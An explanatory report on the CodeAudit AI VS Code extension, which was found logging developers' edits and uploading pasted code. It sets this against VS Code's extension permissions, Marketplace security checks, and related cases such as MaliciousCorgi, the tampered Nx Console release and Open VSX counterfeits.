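# CodeAudit AI: the VS Code extension Akamai found recording developers' edits and uploading pasted code

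## What Akamai reported, and how VS Code extensions work

CodeAudit AI is an extension, or add-on, for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free code editor. Its publisher markets it as an AI code reviewer. In October 2026 Natalie Zargarov, a security researcher at the American internet company Akamai, reported that the extension also monitored developers. From start-up to the end of the session, it observed every edit to ordinary files open in the editor and stored typed, pasted and deleted code in a log on the developer's own machine. Without any request from the developer, it uploaded pasted passages of more than roughly 50 characters and, separately, project metadata such as file paths, branch names and the repository address. It sent both over plain HTTP, which is unencrypted, so anyone on the network path could read or alter them.

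CodeAudit AI didn't need a security hole to do this. VS Code gives every extension on a desktop machine the same access, and many reputable extensions use it. A spelling checker also receives each edit, and an AI assistant also sends code to a server. The case therefore depends on what left the machine, when, and what users knew about it, which is easier to judge with an understanding of how extensions normally behave.

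### From the catalogue to the editor

Extensions supply much of what programmers use VS Code for, including support for particular languages, error checking and AI assistants. Third parties write most of them. *Developers Are Victims Too* (Edirimannage, Elvitigala and colleagues, 2024) describes an extension as a Node.js application. Node.js runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser and gives them direct access to the computer's files and network.

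Every extension has a manifest, a file named `package.json` that gives its name, its publisher, the file where its code begins and when it should start. VS Code joins the publisher and name into a unique identifier, as Microsoft's *Extension Anatomy* explains. CodeAudit AI's is `TejasKulkarni.codeaudit-ai`. Developers can look for it in the editor's list of installed extensions or in `.vscode/extensions` in their home directory, where VS Code stores extension files.

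Most VS Code users install extensions from the Visual Studio Marketplace, Microsoft's official catalogue. Microsoft's terms restrict the Marketplace to Microsoft products, so editors that other companies built on VS Code's open-source code, such as Cursor and Windsurf, rely on Open VSX, a separate catalogue run by the Eclipse Foundation. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes this split.

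Microsoft scans Marketplace packages for malware before it publishes them. According to Microsoft's *Extension runtime security*, since version 1.97 VS Code has shown a dialog the first time a user installs an extension from a third-party publisher, asking them to confirm that they trust that publisher. Confirming also extends trust to the publishers of any other extensions that the first one bundles or depends on. The dialog does not ask the user to approve particular kinds of access, such as reading files or contacting a server.

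Until recently, an AI agent could also install extensions. Version 1.145 of VS Code, dated 4 November 2026, removed the tool that did this from the editor's "Local" agent sessions. According to the release notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *Visual Studio Code Updates & Release Notes*, the agent now lists the extensions a new project needs in a file, and the user reviews and installs them.

### How an extension starts

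An installed extension doesn't run until one of the triggers in its manifest activates it. Microsoft's *Activation Events* lists the possible triggers. `onLanguage:python` starts the extension when the user opens a Python file, `onCommand` when the user runs a particular command, and `workspaceContains` when the project folder contains a certain kind of file. With `*`, the extension starts along with VS Code, and with `onStartupFinished` it starts shortly afterwards. In both cases, the user only has to open the editor.

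VS Code calls an extension's `activate` function only once, the first time any of the extension's declared triggers occurs. In Microsoft's teaching example, the function registers a single command that shows a greeting, and nothing more happens until the user runs the command again. But `activate` can also register listeners, which are pieces of code that the editor calls each time a given event happens. A listener registered at start-up can be in place before the developer types anything, and it can stay there until the editor closes.

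Microsoft advises developers to choose narrow triggers, mostly so that extensions don't waste memory and processor time. So starting with the editor doesn't by itself make an extension suspicious.

Code can run even before `activate`. In October 2026 the security firm Phorion found a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension on Open VSX. Help Net Security reported that the attackers had put their code at the top of the extension's main file, so it ran as soon as Node.js loaded the file, without the user having to click on anything.

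### The extension host and its permissions

VS Code runs extensions in a separate process called the extension host. On a desktop machine, this is normally a Node.js process on the same computer. If the project is on a remote server or in a container, a second extension host runs there, and Microsoft's *Extension Host* notes that most extensions need to run where the project's files are. The browser version of VS Code runs extensions in a browser worker, without Node.js.

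The separate process protects the editor's stability and speed. Microsoft says it stops a badly written extension from slowing the editor's start-up, freezing its windows or altering its interface. On security, however, Microsoft says the extension host has the same permissions as VS Code itself, so an extension can read and write files on the machine, make network requests, start other programs and change the editor's settings.

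Edirimannage and colleagues, who worked with a 2023 version of the editor, trace this to its architecture. VS Code inherits its process structure from the Chromium browser. It sandboxes the process that draws the editor's windows, which confines any problems to that process, but it does not sandbox the extension host, because extensions need the full abilities of Node.js. VS Code also does not give extensions a function for making network requests, so developers use ordinary Node.js packages such as `axios`. These requests do not pass through a check in the editor, so it has no natural point at which to ask the user for consent.

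The operating system still limits an extension to the rights of the logged-in user, which usually don't include administrator rights. In the Claude Code incident, the extension couldn't turn on remote login on most Mac and Windows machines because doing so required administrator rights. These limits don't protect a developer's source code, because the developer's own account can read all of it.

VS Code's Workspace Trust feature restricts what happens when someone opens an unfamiliar project folder (a "workspace"). It protects against hostile code in the project, not against hostile extensions. In restricted mode, VS Code disables extensions unless their manifests declare that they can run there, but Edirimannage and colleagues point out that the extension's author makes that declaration.

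Unlike VS Code, Android requires an app to get the user's permission before it can reach certain data or functions. Chrome requires a browser extension to declare what it needs, then shows the user a prompt, such as one warning that the extension can read and change data on every website. According to Security Boulevard (2026), a VS Code extension described as only tidying up data files has the same technical capabilities as one that manages a company's cloud servers.

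Users have asked for more control over VS Code extensions for years. In June 2018, a GitHub user, PowerWeb5 (2018), proposed browser-style prompts and opt-outs for them. The request had 62 comments and was still open in January 2025. In June 2026, InfoQ (2026) reported a similar proposal from a commenter, who wanted sandboxed extensions with explicit permissions, modeled on phones.

Edirimannage and colleagues think VS Code still doesn't confine extensions because a real fix would mean redesigning the editor while keeping thousands of existing extensions working. They also suspect that Microsoft left extensions unconfined to encourage a rich catalogue, though this is a guess. They mention one earlier attempt at a permission system, whose author tested it on just 56 extensions and could not fully work out which permissions each Node.js package would need.

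Microsoft has built controls of this kind for other parts of the editor. Version 1.127, from July 2026, asks the user before a web page in the built-in browser can use the camera, location or clipboard, and on macOS and Linux it can run AI agents' terminal commands in a sandbox with no network access, as @IT reported in *「AIのクレジット浪費」をどう防ぐ？* (2026). These controls don't restrict an extension's own code, which still runs with the editor's permissions.

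Permission prompts offer limited protection, however. Chrome has them, and Akamai's *Enterprise AI Usage Risk Report 2026* still named silent browser extensions as a threat to companies' critical data. Prompts are especially unhelpful for judging AI code reviewers, which need to read files and contact a server to do their job. A prompt for CodeAudit AI would have listed the same two permissions as a prompt for any legitimate competitor.

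### The document-change event

The listener at the centre of Akamai's report uses `onDidChangeTextDocument`, a standard event in VS Code's programming interface. According to Microsoft's *VS Code API*, VS Code emits this event whenever a text document changes. Usually the contents have changed, but the event also fires when only the document's status changes, for example from unsaved to saved. An extension registers once and then receives the event for every open document, whatever the language and whichever extension the developer is using.

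Each time, the listener receives the document itself, a list of changes and sometimes a reason for them, as the reference page *Interface TextDocumentChangeEvent* shows. *Interface TextDocumentContentChangeEvent* lists what each change contains: the range of text replaced, where that range began, its length, and the new text. Simple edits look like this.

| What the developer does | Length of the replaced range | New text |
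|---|---|---|
| Types the letter x | 0 | x |
| Deletes a 20-character line | 20 | (empty) |
| Pastes 300 characters | 0 | the 300 characters |
| Pastes 300 characters over a selected 20-character line | 20 | the 300 characters |

The event gives the length and position of deleted text, but not the text itself. The document has already changed by the time the listener runs, so an extension that records deleted code has to keep its own copy of the earlier text. The event also has no field that marks a change as a paste. An extension has to infer pasting from the size of the insertion, so it is likely to misread some edits. For example, a long suggestion from an AI assistant can also arrive as one large insertion.

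Many everyday editor features depend on this event. A spelling checker needs it to underline mistakes as the user types, a formatter can use it to correct indentation, and an AI assistant needs the current text to suggest what comes next. Language tools often keep a full copy of the document. The protocol documentation in *Interface DidChangeTextDocumentParams* describes how to do this by starting with the same contents as the editor and applying every change in the order received. The C++ tool clangd accepts a stream of these changes, and LLVM's *clang::clangd::DidChangeTextDocumentParams Struct Reference* includes a setting for whether a given version of the file should produce error messages. Dendron's *Text Document Service*, part of a note-taking extension, uses the event to update notes as the user types but doesn't update its main index until the user saves.

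So a listener on every edit is weak evidence that an extension is misusing code. Spell checkers and language tools can process edits on the developer's own machine and discard the text they no longer need. It matters more whether an extension keeps the text or sends it anywhere.

### The ordinary path of an AI review

AI tools usually have to send code to another computer, because most of them rely on models too large for a laptop. In a typical review, the developer selects a function or a file and chooses a command from a menu. The extension sends the selected code, an instruction and perhaps some surrounding context over an encrypted connection to its back end, which is a remote server. The back end passes the request to a language model, often one that another company runs, and the model's answer comes back to the editor. GitHub (2026) describes a small version of the first step in its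 notes on the February 2026 release of VS Code, where users of the Copilot command-line assistant can right-click to send it a snippet of code. Some extensions avoid sending code elsewhere by using a model on the developer's own computer.

The developer's request here starts the transfer and sets its scope, since the developer has just chosen the code and knows roughly what will leave the machine. Assistants that complete code as one types give the developer less control over what is sent and when, because they may send the text around the cursor at every pause. Users can still see the suggestions appear, which gives them some reason to suspect that code has gone to a model, whereas a background upload that shows nothing on the screen gives them no such clue.

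### Why project folders hold secrets

The data that leaves the machine may include secrets as well as program code. In software security, a secret is a credential that gives access to a system. Datadog's documentation for its own VS Code scanning extension lists API keys, tokens and passwords as examples. A program under development needs credentials to connect to real databases, payment services and cloud accounts. Developers commonly keep them in a plain-text file named `.env` in the project folder, with one name and value per line. Other credentials end up in configuration files, or directly in the code after a hurried test.

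Teams normally tell Git, the version-control system that most of them use, to leave the `.env` file out of the shared repository, which keeps the secrets away from colleagues and the public. An extension can still read the file because it has the developer's own access rights to the folder. This doesn't attract attention because, as Aikido observes, developers read `.env` files dozens of times a day. Microsoft apparently expects extension authors to make mistakes with these files, since its packaging tool checks them and blocks publication if it finds a secret.

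Credentials are also stored outside the project. The tampered Claude Code extension collected the names of up to 40 environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to each program) that appeared to hold keys, tokens or passwords. It did not collect the values, but the attackers could tell from the names which machines were worth returning to. Edirimannage and colleagues found 14 extensions that directly opened files holding cloud access tokens or the private keys for SSH, the standard method of logging in to remote servers.

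An extension can obtain a secret without opening any of these files. People usually copy a long access key from a provider's website and paste it into the editor, and the document-change event then sends the full key to every extension listening for that event.

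## 2023 to 2025: first measurements of code-sending extensions, and Microsoft's checks

The first large count of VS Code extensions that send source code to other computers dates from 2023. Between 15 July and 16 October of that year, Edirimannage and colleagues downloaded 52,880 extensions from the Marketplace and tried to identify those that could harm developers. Other researchers still cite their headline figure, though it mostly doesn't measure spying.

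### How the 2023 study worked

The researchers began with static analysis, examining the packages without running them. They read each extension's manifest and checked which editor functions its code called. They also submitted every package to VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines, and used Retire.js to look for bundled components with published security flaws.

They then chose 2,698 extensions to run, 2,365 of them because they appeared to make network requests and the rest because something in the static analysis looked suspicious. They ran the extensions in a modified copy of VS Code 1.80 that logged which editor functions they used. The extensions' web traffic went through a proxy, a program that sits between a computer and the internet and can record what passes. The researchers installed the proxy's certificate on the test machine so that they could decrypt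 the traffic.

Static analysis can show that an extension is able to send code, and a proxy can record what it actually sends during a test. If the extension uploads code only after a particular action, such as a long paste, and the tester never performs that action, the proxy will not record the upload.

The study sorted threats into three groups. Malicious extensions are designed to do harm, and vulnerable ones contain flaws that others could exploit. "Privacy-invasive" extensions go beyond their intended scope, for instance by monitoring changes in the workspace or sending data to an outside server without the user's consent. This last definition doesn't depend on the author's motives or on whether the advertised feature works, so an extension that reviews code well could still meet it.

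### Who received the code

Edirimannage and colleagues found 108 extensions that sent source code over the internet. They also checked whether each extension's Marketplace page made clear who received the code.

| Purpose or destination | Extensions | Unclear about the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 78 | 27 |
| Translation services | 17 | 12 |
| Sharing code snippets | 4 | None reported |
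| Finding synonyms | 3 | 2 |
| Deploying code | 3 | 0 |
| Online code playground, vulnerability scanner and variable naming (one each) | 3 | 3 |

So users of 44 of the 108 extensions, about two in five, could not easily find out where their code was going. The 78 apparently include two extensions that used locally run models, so those two may not have sent code off the user's computer.

Not all 108 extensions are privacy-invasive by the study's own definition. An extension for sharing snippets, for example, has to send them somewhere, and its users presumably know that. The count also doesn't separate code that a developer chose to send from code that an extension sent unasked, the distinction that matters most for CodeAudit AI.

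The count is probably also too low. The 108 extensions had 560,666 installs in total. Tabnine, a single AI coding assistant, had more than 6.8 million according to *Protect Your Secrets* (Liu, Tantithamthavorn and Li, 2024), so it can hardly have been among them. One possible reason is that Edirimannage and colleagues looked for networking extensions partly through the third-party packages that extensions commonly use for requests, but Node.js can also make requests without them.

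Extensions also collected data other than source code. The study identified 46 that tracked users or their projects (its summary table lists 49), and 28 of the 46 did not disclose it. Code Time, which measures how long people spend programming and had 425,386 downloads, collected usernames, computer names, project names and detailed folder paths. The researchers said it did so without users' knowledge. Another 12 extensions sent personal information or logs, 11 of them without telling developers beforehand. Logs such as error reports can reveal a good deal about the code that produced them.

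The researchers also found that 60 extensions weakened the protection of data in transit with a setting that turns off certificate checks. A program uses these checks to confirm that it has reached the right server. Without them, someone on the network path can impersonate the server and read encrypted traffic. One of the 60 was the AI extension Black Box, which had 130,913 downloads.

### Why 5.6% is the wrong number to quote

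The paper's abstract reports "suspicious behavior" in 5.6% of extensions, or 2,969 of the 52,880. But 2,620 of those are included because Retire.js found a component with a known flaw. An outdated component can be a security problem, and the researchers built a demonstration extension that exploited the most severe flaws, but having such a component is not evidence that an extension collects data.

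Without those, the table lists 349 extensions, or about 0.7% of the total. The three privacy rows (tracking, code sharing and other data sharing) add up to 172, or 0.3%, and code sharing alone comes to 0.2%. These figures are better starting points for thinking about undisclosed collection, though they have the problems described above. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a study of add-on instructions for AI agents, repeats the 5.6% figure as the share of extensions with suspicious behaviour and doesn't mention the flawed components.

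The paper's install figures are also inconsistent. Its table lists 61,290,445 total installs for the flagged extensions, while the text gives 613 million. The table's rows add up to the smaller number, and the larger is almost exactly ten times as big, so a misplaced decimal point seems likely. The table and text also disagree about the extensions with known flaws, which have about 52 million installs in the table and about 152 million in the text. If the text is right on that point, the total would be roughly 161 million, which matches neither published figure. None of these totals is a number of people, since one developer can install many extensions.

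### Later studies measured other things

The 2023 count is also old for a field that has changed quickly. *"My productivity is boosted, but ..."* (2025), a study of users' reviews of AI coding assistants, found that AI extensions made up 1.64% of the Marketplace and that 90.2% of them had appeared between 2022 and 2024. Many therefore arrived after the crawl ended. The ten most popular AI extensions accounted for 86% of all installs of such tools. A count of extensions can therefore be a poor measure of how many developers are exposed.

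Newer research has not repeated the measurement. Liu and colleagues examined 27,261 extensions and found that 2,325 of them, or 8.5%, exposed credentials to other extensions, for example by keeping an API key in settings that every extension can read. A malicious extension could exploit this weakness, but the study did not measure how many extensions are malicious. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) analysed the contents of extensions from Open VSX, not their behaviour. Zhauniarovich and Alachkar, in *VSMEx*, are collecting copies of extensions that Microsoft has removed as malicious, so their collection excludes any that have not been detected.

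*Impossible to hide secret* (2026) is the closest thing to an update on unrequested uploads. It analysed users' posts about privacy and security in AI code editors. Transparency questions made up 45.9% of the privacy issues, and reports of data sent without explicit consent made up 4.1%. In one post, a user who had inspected the traffic through a proxy said that VS Code had sent source code and project files even with telemetry (the reporting of usage data to a program's maker) turned off. These percentages are shares of complaints, and users who never inspect their traffic wouldn't know of an upload to report, so the figures can't show how common such uploads are.

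### What Microsoft checks before and after publication

Edirimannage and colleagues described a Marketplace that relied mainly on a virus scan, a badge for publishers and a list of extensions to remove. By June 2025, Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025) described a longer sequence of checks, most of which look for malware. Detecting an extension that does its advertised job while quietly collecting code is a different problem.

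The malware scan before publication uses several antivirus engines and covers both new extensions and updates. These engines are good at recognising code that resembles known malware. They have much less evidence for judging an AI reviewer, because it is meant to send text to a server. The engines also disagree a lot. In the 2023 study, 835 extensions were flagged by at least one engine, but only 26 reached the researchers' threshold of four.

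Microsoft scans each package again soon after publication, and periodically rescans the whole catalogue, because antivirus databases can lag behind new threats. Rescanning can catch code that someone has since identified as malicious, but it does little about an extension nobody has looked at. Checkmarx's *How we take down malicious Visual Studio Code extensions* describes a data-stealing extension that went online in May 2024. Checkmarx found and reported it on 25 September 2025, and Microsoft removed it the next day. Very few people had installed it, which may be partly why it stayed online so long.

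The sandbox run is more promising. Microsoft runs each incoming VS Code extension in an isolated virtual machine and watches for malicious behaviour, which could in principle reveal an upload that begins as soon as the editor starts. The test would have to paste something to catch an upload triggered by pasting, and Microsoft doesn't describe what its tests do inside the editor. Even if the system detected code going to an AI reviewer's server, it would still have to determine that no one had asked for a review. That requires comparing the traffic with both the user's actions and the publisher's description, which is much harder than detecting behaviour such as encrypting files for ransom.

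There is some direct evidence that harmful extensions can pass these checks. Liu and colleagues built extensions to demonstrate how to steal other extensions' credentials. The Marketplace accepted them, and the researchers then took them down. Raphael Silva of the security company Aikido reported that in May 2026, Microsoft's systems also failed to flag a hijacked release of Nx Console, an extension with 2.2 million installs, when the attackers uploaded it.

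User reports are the only check explicitly aimed at how extensions collect and send data. Microsoft gives "invasive data collection" and sending data to suspicious servers as examples of what to report. Users had reported over 100 extensions in 2025 by the June post. Microsoft says its support team usually replies within one business day and security experts then examine the extension, so a report about undisclosed collection should at least reach someone who can judge it.

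Users have to notice a problem before they can report it, and few developers run a proxy to see what data an extension such as a spelling checker sends. Reporting could also be awkward. Under a copy of the post, one reader complained to Microsoft that they had spent 30 minutes looking for a way to report an extension. The post's author replied that the link was in the "More Info" section of the extension's web page, and also offered an email address.

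When Microsoft decides that an extension is malicious, it removes the extension from the Marketplace and adds it to a block list. VS Code then automatically uninstalls existing copies and refuses new installations. This happens only after someone has judged the extension malicious, and it can't retrieve code the extension has already sent. Checkmarx warns that copies of the extension may also survive in other catalogues or in a company's own mirror.

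By 11 June 2025 Microsoft had reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code that year and removed 110. These extensions had already attracted suspicion, so the removal rate of four in five can't be applied to the Marketplace as a whole. Microsoft didn't say how many of the 110 had collected data without disclosing it, and the number of unreviewed extensions that did so is unknown.

Microsoft's other measures address different problems. It signs packages so that the editor can detect tampering, but this doesn't catch code that the publisher included. It also looks for unusual download patterns and for names that imitate popular publishers. Since June 2026, VS Code has waited two hours before automatically installing a new version, which gives a publisher whose account has been hijacked time to withdraw the release. A publisher whose product is designed to collect data has no reason to do so.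 Trusted publishers such as Microsoft, GitHub and OpenAI are exempt from the delay, according to InfoQ.

### The badge and the trust dialog

Two further measures leave the decision to the user. A blue check mark next to a publisher's name means the publisher has proved that it owns a web domain. Koi, a security company that sells tools for managing such software, complained that anyone could get the mark by buying a $5 domain. It counted about 1,800 verified publishers among roughly 45,000. Microsoft has since added a requirement that the publisher's domain and extensions have been in good standing for at least six months.

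Requiring six months of good standing excludes throwaway accounts, but not extensions whose data collection nobody has noticed. In the 2023 study, which predates the stricter rule, 7% of the extensions that the researchers tagged for harmful content had the badge. Nx Console had the badge in 2026.

Marketplace pages often link to a public repository where a cautious user could read the source code, but Koi found that the Marketplace didn't check whether the publisher owned that repository or whether its code matched the package. In June 2025 Microsoft said it was reviewing extensions that copied other projects' repository links. That review addresses impersonation, but doesn't establish whether a publisher's own repository contains all of the extension's code.

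The publisher-trust dialog concerns only who made an extension, and users don't see it for every extension. According to Microsoft's *January 2025 (version 1.97)* (2025), the release notes for the version that introduced the dialog, VS Code automatically trusted the publishers of any extensions users had installed before upgrading. The dialog also doesn't reappear when a user installs another extension from a trusted publisher. Users can later withdraw their trust through a command in the editor.

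The dialog can inconvenience legitimate projects. The team behind the official Swift extension moved it to a new publisher account just as VS Code 1.97 came out and had to apply to Microsoft for trusted status, as they explained in *VS Code Swift Extension Migration*. The warning appeared because the account name was new, not because the extension's behavior had changed. The dialog may usefully make someone hesitate over an unfamiliar publisher, but it doesn't help them tell an honest AI review extension from one that also collects pasted code.

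### The Material Theme case

Microsoft's most prominent removal of this period was a mistake. Material Theme – Free changes the editor's colours and had nearly 4 million installs. In late February 2025 Microsoft took it off the Marketplace, uninstalled it from users' machines and banned its developer, Mattia Astorino, whose extensions had more than 13 million installs in total.

*VS Code Material Theme is Not a Malware* (Huli, 2025) reproduces the statements that followed. A member of the VS Code team wrote that someone in the community had found signs of malicious intent, and that Microsoft's researchers had confirmed this and found more suspicious code. The official reason for removing the theme was its heavily obfuscated code (deliberately made hard to read) and unreasonable dependencies, including a utility for starting other programs. A colour theme normally doesn't need obfuscated code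 or dependencies like these.

Astorino replied that the theme had never contained anything harmful. In a statement quoted by TechRadar's *VSCode extensions pulled over security risks*, he said the only problem was an outdated component he had used since 2016 to display release notes. He also objected that Microsoft had never contacted him, before or after the ban, or asked to see the readable source code.

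Huli thought the theme was suspicious but found no published evidence that it was malicious, and nobody had shown it communicating with a malicious server. The references to usernames and passwords probably came from a component that interprets web addresses, which can contain both. Someone who had examined the code said the utility for starting programs belonged to a build script. Huli hadn't personally checked either explanation.

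On 12 March Microsoft reversed its verdict. Scott Hanselman, its vice president for developer community, apologised and wrote that the publisher had been "mistakenly flagged". He explained that the themes had set off several of Microsoft's internal malware indicators and that "our investigation came to the wrong conclusion". He said the extensions were safe and that Microsoft had restored them. SC Media's *Microsoft restores VS Code theme flagged as malicious* also reported the apology and a promise to clarify the policy on obfuscated code and improve the scanners and the investigation process.

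The original researchers did not fully agree with Microsoft's retraction. In an update dated the same day, Koi welcomed the theme's return but still wrote that the publisher had removed a "malicious dependency". One of the researchers, Amit Assaraf, told the news site BleepingComputer that the code was malicious, although the publisher had meant no harm, and that Microsoft had acted too quickly. Huli noted that no evidence for this had appeared. On the public evidence, Microsoft's retraction is more credible, particularly because the company was admitting its own embarrassing error.

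Microsoft had acted on how the code looked and what it might be able to do, which misled its reviewers about a harmless theme. An extension that does collect code could just as easily lack those signs. In its June post, Microsoft advised publishers to avoid obfuscation because readable code is much less likely to trigger a false alarm. But a few lines of readable JavaScript can upload whatever a developer pastes. To tell whether an extension is doing this, a reviewer needs a record of the traffic and of what the user was doing at the time.

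## January to August 2026: other extensions found collecting developers' data

In January 2026 Koi reported that two AI coding assistants on the Marketplace were sending developers' files to a server in China without consent. They are the closest precedent for CodeAudit AI because both worked as advertised. A developer could select code, ask a question about it and get a useful answer. Koi named the pair "MaliciousCorgi" and found identical data-collection code in both, although they had different publishers.

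ChatGPT - 中文版 ("Chinese edition"; `whensunset.chatgpt-china`) had 1,340,869 installs, and ChatMoss, also called CodeMoss (`zhukunpeng.chat-moss`), had 151,751, according to The Hacker News.

### What the two assistants collected

Both extensions offered autocomplete, which sent about 20 lines of code from around the cursor to an AI server. Koi considers this normal for an AI assistant, but it also found three hidden "channels" unrelated to the suggestions.

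| Function | What set it off | What it took |
|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | The developer typing | About 20 lines around the cursor |
| File monitoring | Opening or editing a file | The whole file |
| Bulk collection | A command from the server | Up to 50 files at a time, of any type except images |
| Analytics | A hidden web page inside the editor | Details of the device and the user's behaviour |

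The extensions monitored files through the document-change event and took the whole document each time, not just the latest change. Typing one letter in a 1,000-line file could therefore send all 1,000 lines, about fifty times as much as autocomplete needed.

Sending a fresh copy after each edit also captured text that the developer soon deleted, such as a password pasted into a file for a few seconds. Just opening a file triggered the transfer, so a developer who opened a `.env` file to check one setting would have sent every credential in it.

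The extension encoded each file in Base64, which represents data as text characters but doesn't keep it secret. It then passed the result to a webview, a web page that an extension can display inside VS Code. Koi says the files then went to the server, but it explains this step in less detail than the transfer to the webview.

This route can mislead a reviewer who searches only the extension's own code for uploads. Koi's scan page for ChatMoss includes an AI-generated summary of the extension's code. The summary lists no network communication or obfuscation and describes the extension as handling files "internally without suspicious operations". The same page rates the extension a critical risk because of its link to MaliciousCorgi. The summary probably missed the network requests because it covered only the extension's own code, while a web page it loaded made the requests.

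The second channel, bulk collection, worked regardless of what the developer opened. The server could add an instruction to any ordinary reply, in a field called `jumpUrl`. Despite the field's name, the webview read its contents as structured data and forwarded them to the extension. If they contained the command `getFilesList`, the extension gathered up to 50 files from the workspace and sent them without showing the user anything.

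Fifty files could be all of a small project or a small part of a large one, but the server could repeat the command. The function excluded images, which suggests it was meant to collect text, including any secrets in the project folder. Someone testing the extension would not see bulk collection if the server sent no command during the test.

The third channel used another page inside the webview, with a width and height of zero pixels. This page loaded four commercial analytics kits: Zhuge.io, GrowingIO, TalkingData and Baidu Analytics. Companies use such kits to recognise devices and track what people do in an app or on a website. Koi fetched the page and found that its title meant "ChatMoss Data Tracking".

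Koi first suggests that the operators might have used these profiles to choose whose files to take, but later writes as if they definitely knew who had the most valuable code. The evidence it describes doesn't establish that. Ordinary software makers also use analytics kits to count users and see which features are popular. Hiding the page from users is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show what anyone did with the data.

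The server's location in China is also weak evidence, since the larger extension was aimed at Chinese speakers and would be expected to use a server there. The case against the two extensions rests on the amount of code they took and the lack of disclosure.

### What 1.5 million installs can and can't show

The two install counts add up to 1,492,620. Koi ends its report by saying that 1.5 million developers "ended up with their workspaces harvested", but its findings don't support this. The number of installs isn't the number of developers, and some users may have stopped using the extensions after a day. Koi also doesn't say when the collection code first appeared, so some people may have installed and removed an extension before the code was added.

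The claim is weakest for bulk collection, which required a command from the server. Earlier in the same report, Koi describes a developer's code as "one server command away" from being taken, but it gives no evidence that the server ever sent that command to a real user. File monitoring needed no command, so the extensions presumably did send files from people who used them while this code was active. Nobody has published how many people were affected, and Koi doesn't link any stolen project or misused password to the extensions.

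Both extensions were still on the Marketplace when Koi published its findings. The Hacker News and TechRadar's *Malicious Microsoft VSCode AI extensions might have hit over 1.5 million users* also reported that they were still available. Neither Koi nor The Hacker News gives a removal date or a reply from either extension's publisher.

That delay seems at odds with Microsoft's (2025) statement that it removes malware immediately after finding it. But Checkmarx, which regularly reports extensions to Microsoft, says that reviewers sometimes have further questions because they don't want to remove a legitimate extension unfairly, and that removal then takes days. Reviewers are likely to have such questions about a functioning AI assistant, especially after Microsoft's mistake over Material Theme. During those extra days, however, the extension continues to read its users' files.

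### Nx Console: a trusted extension with a tampered update

The most damaging case of the period involved Nx Console, a legitimate extension that helps developers manage projects built with Nx, a tool for large codebases. On 18 May 2026, attackers used a real contributor's account to publish a tampered version, 18.95.0.

Hsu (2026) traced the attack for the Nx team in *Postmortem*. It began a week earlier with a different project, TanStack, which makes components for web developers. On 11 May attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages, and an Nx contributor installed one of them 77 minutes after it appeared. The project the contributor was working on had a setting to reject packages less than seven days old, but its version of the package manager, pnpm, was too old to recognise the setting and ignored it without a warning. The malware obtained and used the contributor's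 GitHub access token within 74 seconds of running.

The attackers uploaded the tampered extension to the Marketplace at 12:30 UTC on 18 May. Six minutes later a maintainer received the email that the Marketplace sends to publishers after every upload. The maintainer wasn't expecting a release and withdrew it. The Marketplace registered the withdrawal at 12:48, after the version had been live for 18 minutes. Hsu's summary gives about 11 minutes, which is the time from the email to the withdrawal. Open VSX doesn't send such emails, and the copy there stayed up for about 36 minutes.

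Brown reports in *GitHub breached via a malicious VS Code extension* that the attackers added 2,777 bytes of JavaScript, which ran when the extension started. The malware searched for SSH keys, `.env` files, cloud credentials and access tokens, and it could read from the 1Password password manager if the developer had a command-line session open. It also installed a back door so that the attackers could return. Unlike the MaliciousCorgi extensions, it mainly targeted credentials rather than what the developer was writing.

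One of the affected machines belonged to a GitHub employee. GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) says that a poisoned VS Code extension compromised the device and that attackers copied internal repositories. It calls their claim of about 3,800 repositories "directionally consistent" with the company's own findings. GitHub didn't name the extension, but the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies it as Nx Console 18.95.0. The attackers offered the stolen material for at least $50,000, according to The Next Web's *GitHub confirms hackers stole thousands of internal code repositories*.

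GitHub found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' own repositories, but some of the internal repositories contained customer information, such as excerpts from support conversations. As a precaution, GitHub also replaced the key it uses to sign GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines. Administrators had to install the new key before they could apply further updates.

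Nx Console had 2.2 million installs in total, but most of those users never received the tampered version. Microsoft recorded 28 installs of it, and Open VSX recorded 41 downloads from 21 internet addresses. Nx's telemetry showed that the tampered version started up about 6,000 times.

Hsu couldn't fully explain the gap. Activations would normally outnumber installs, since an extension can start many times on one machine. Microsoft's figure may also leave out automatic updates, and so miss most of the people at risk. The thieves took about 3,800 repositories through just one employee's machine. MaliciousCorgi, with about 1.5 million installs, has no publicly documented theft on that scale.

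Carefully examining Nx Console before installing it would not have protected developers, because the version they examined was clean. A short delay before updating would have helped much more. VS Code's two-hour wait, introduced in June, would have outlasted the 18 minutes, at least for users who relied on automatic updates.

### The Open VSX counterfeits

In August 2026 Manifold Security reported 77 counterfeit extensions that had appeared on Open VSX between 26 July and 1 August. Each one copied the name and namespace (the publisher part of the identifier) of a real extension but came from an account that didn't own them. *Fake Open VSX Extensions Harvest Private Repo and CI Data* (Mascellino, 2026) lists AMD, LEGO Education, Azure and a US federal agency among the names the counterfeiters used. All 77 contacted the same domain, which was registered 11 days before the first one appeared.

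Counterfeits had also appeared in 2025. The data-stealing extension that Checkmarx reported that September was one of three that imitated Automated Logic, a maker of building-control systems. Another replaced a letter "l" in the company's name with the digit 1. The three had 86 installs in total. The Open VSX counterfeits could use correctly spelled names because Open VSX and the Marketplace have separate rules about who owns a name, so a name that belongs to a company on one may be free for anyone to take on the other.

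Automatic installation makes this more dangerous. Pluto Security's *The Importer Syndrome x Count Dooku 2.0* reports that when developers switch from VS Code to an editor based on it, some of these editors import their extensions by looking up each name on Open VSX and installing whatever they find, either silently or after a prompt that shows only the familiar name. Open VSX warns about such extensions on its website, but users don't see the warning inside the editor.

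Pluto found that throwaway accounts had taken the names of 150 popular extensions in this way. The originals had over 46 million installs on VS Code, but that figure doesn't measure how many people got one of the copies. Pluto found the copies' code harmless at the time, but warned that their owners could change it later through an automatic update. Open VSX removed the copies after Pluto's report.

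Of Manifold's 77 counterfeits, 58 sent only basic details such as the computer's name. The other 19 also sent the user's login name, a machine identifier and information about the repository open in the editor, including the organisation that owned it, the current branch, the latest commit (saved change) and the domain of the developer's email address.

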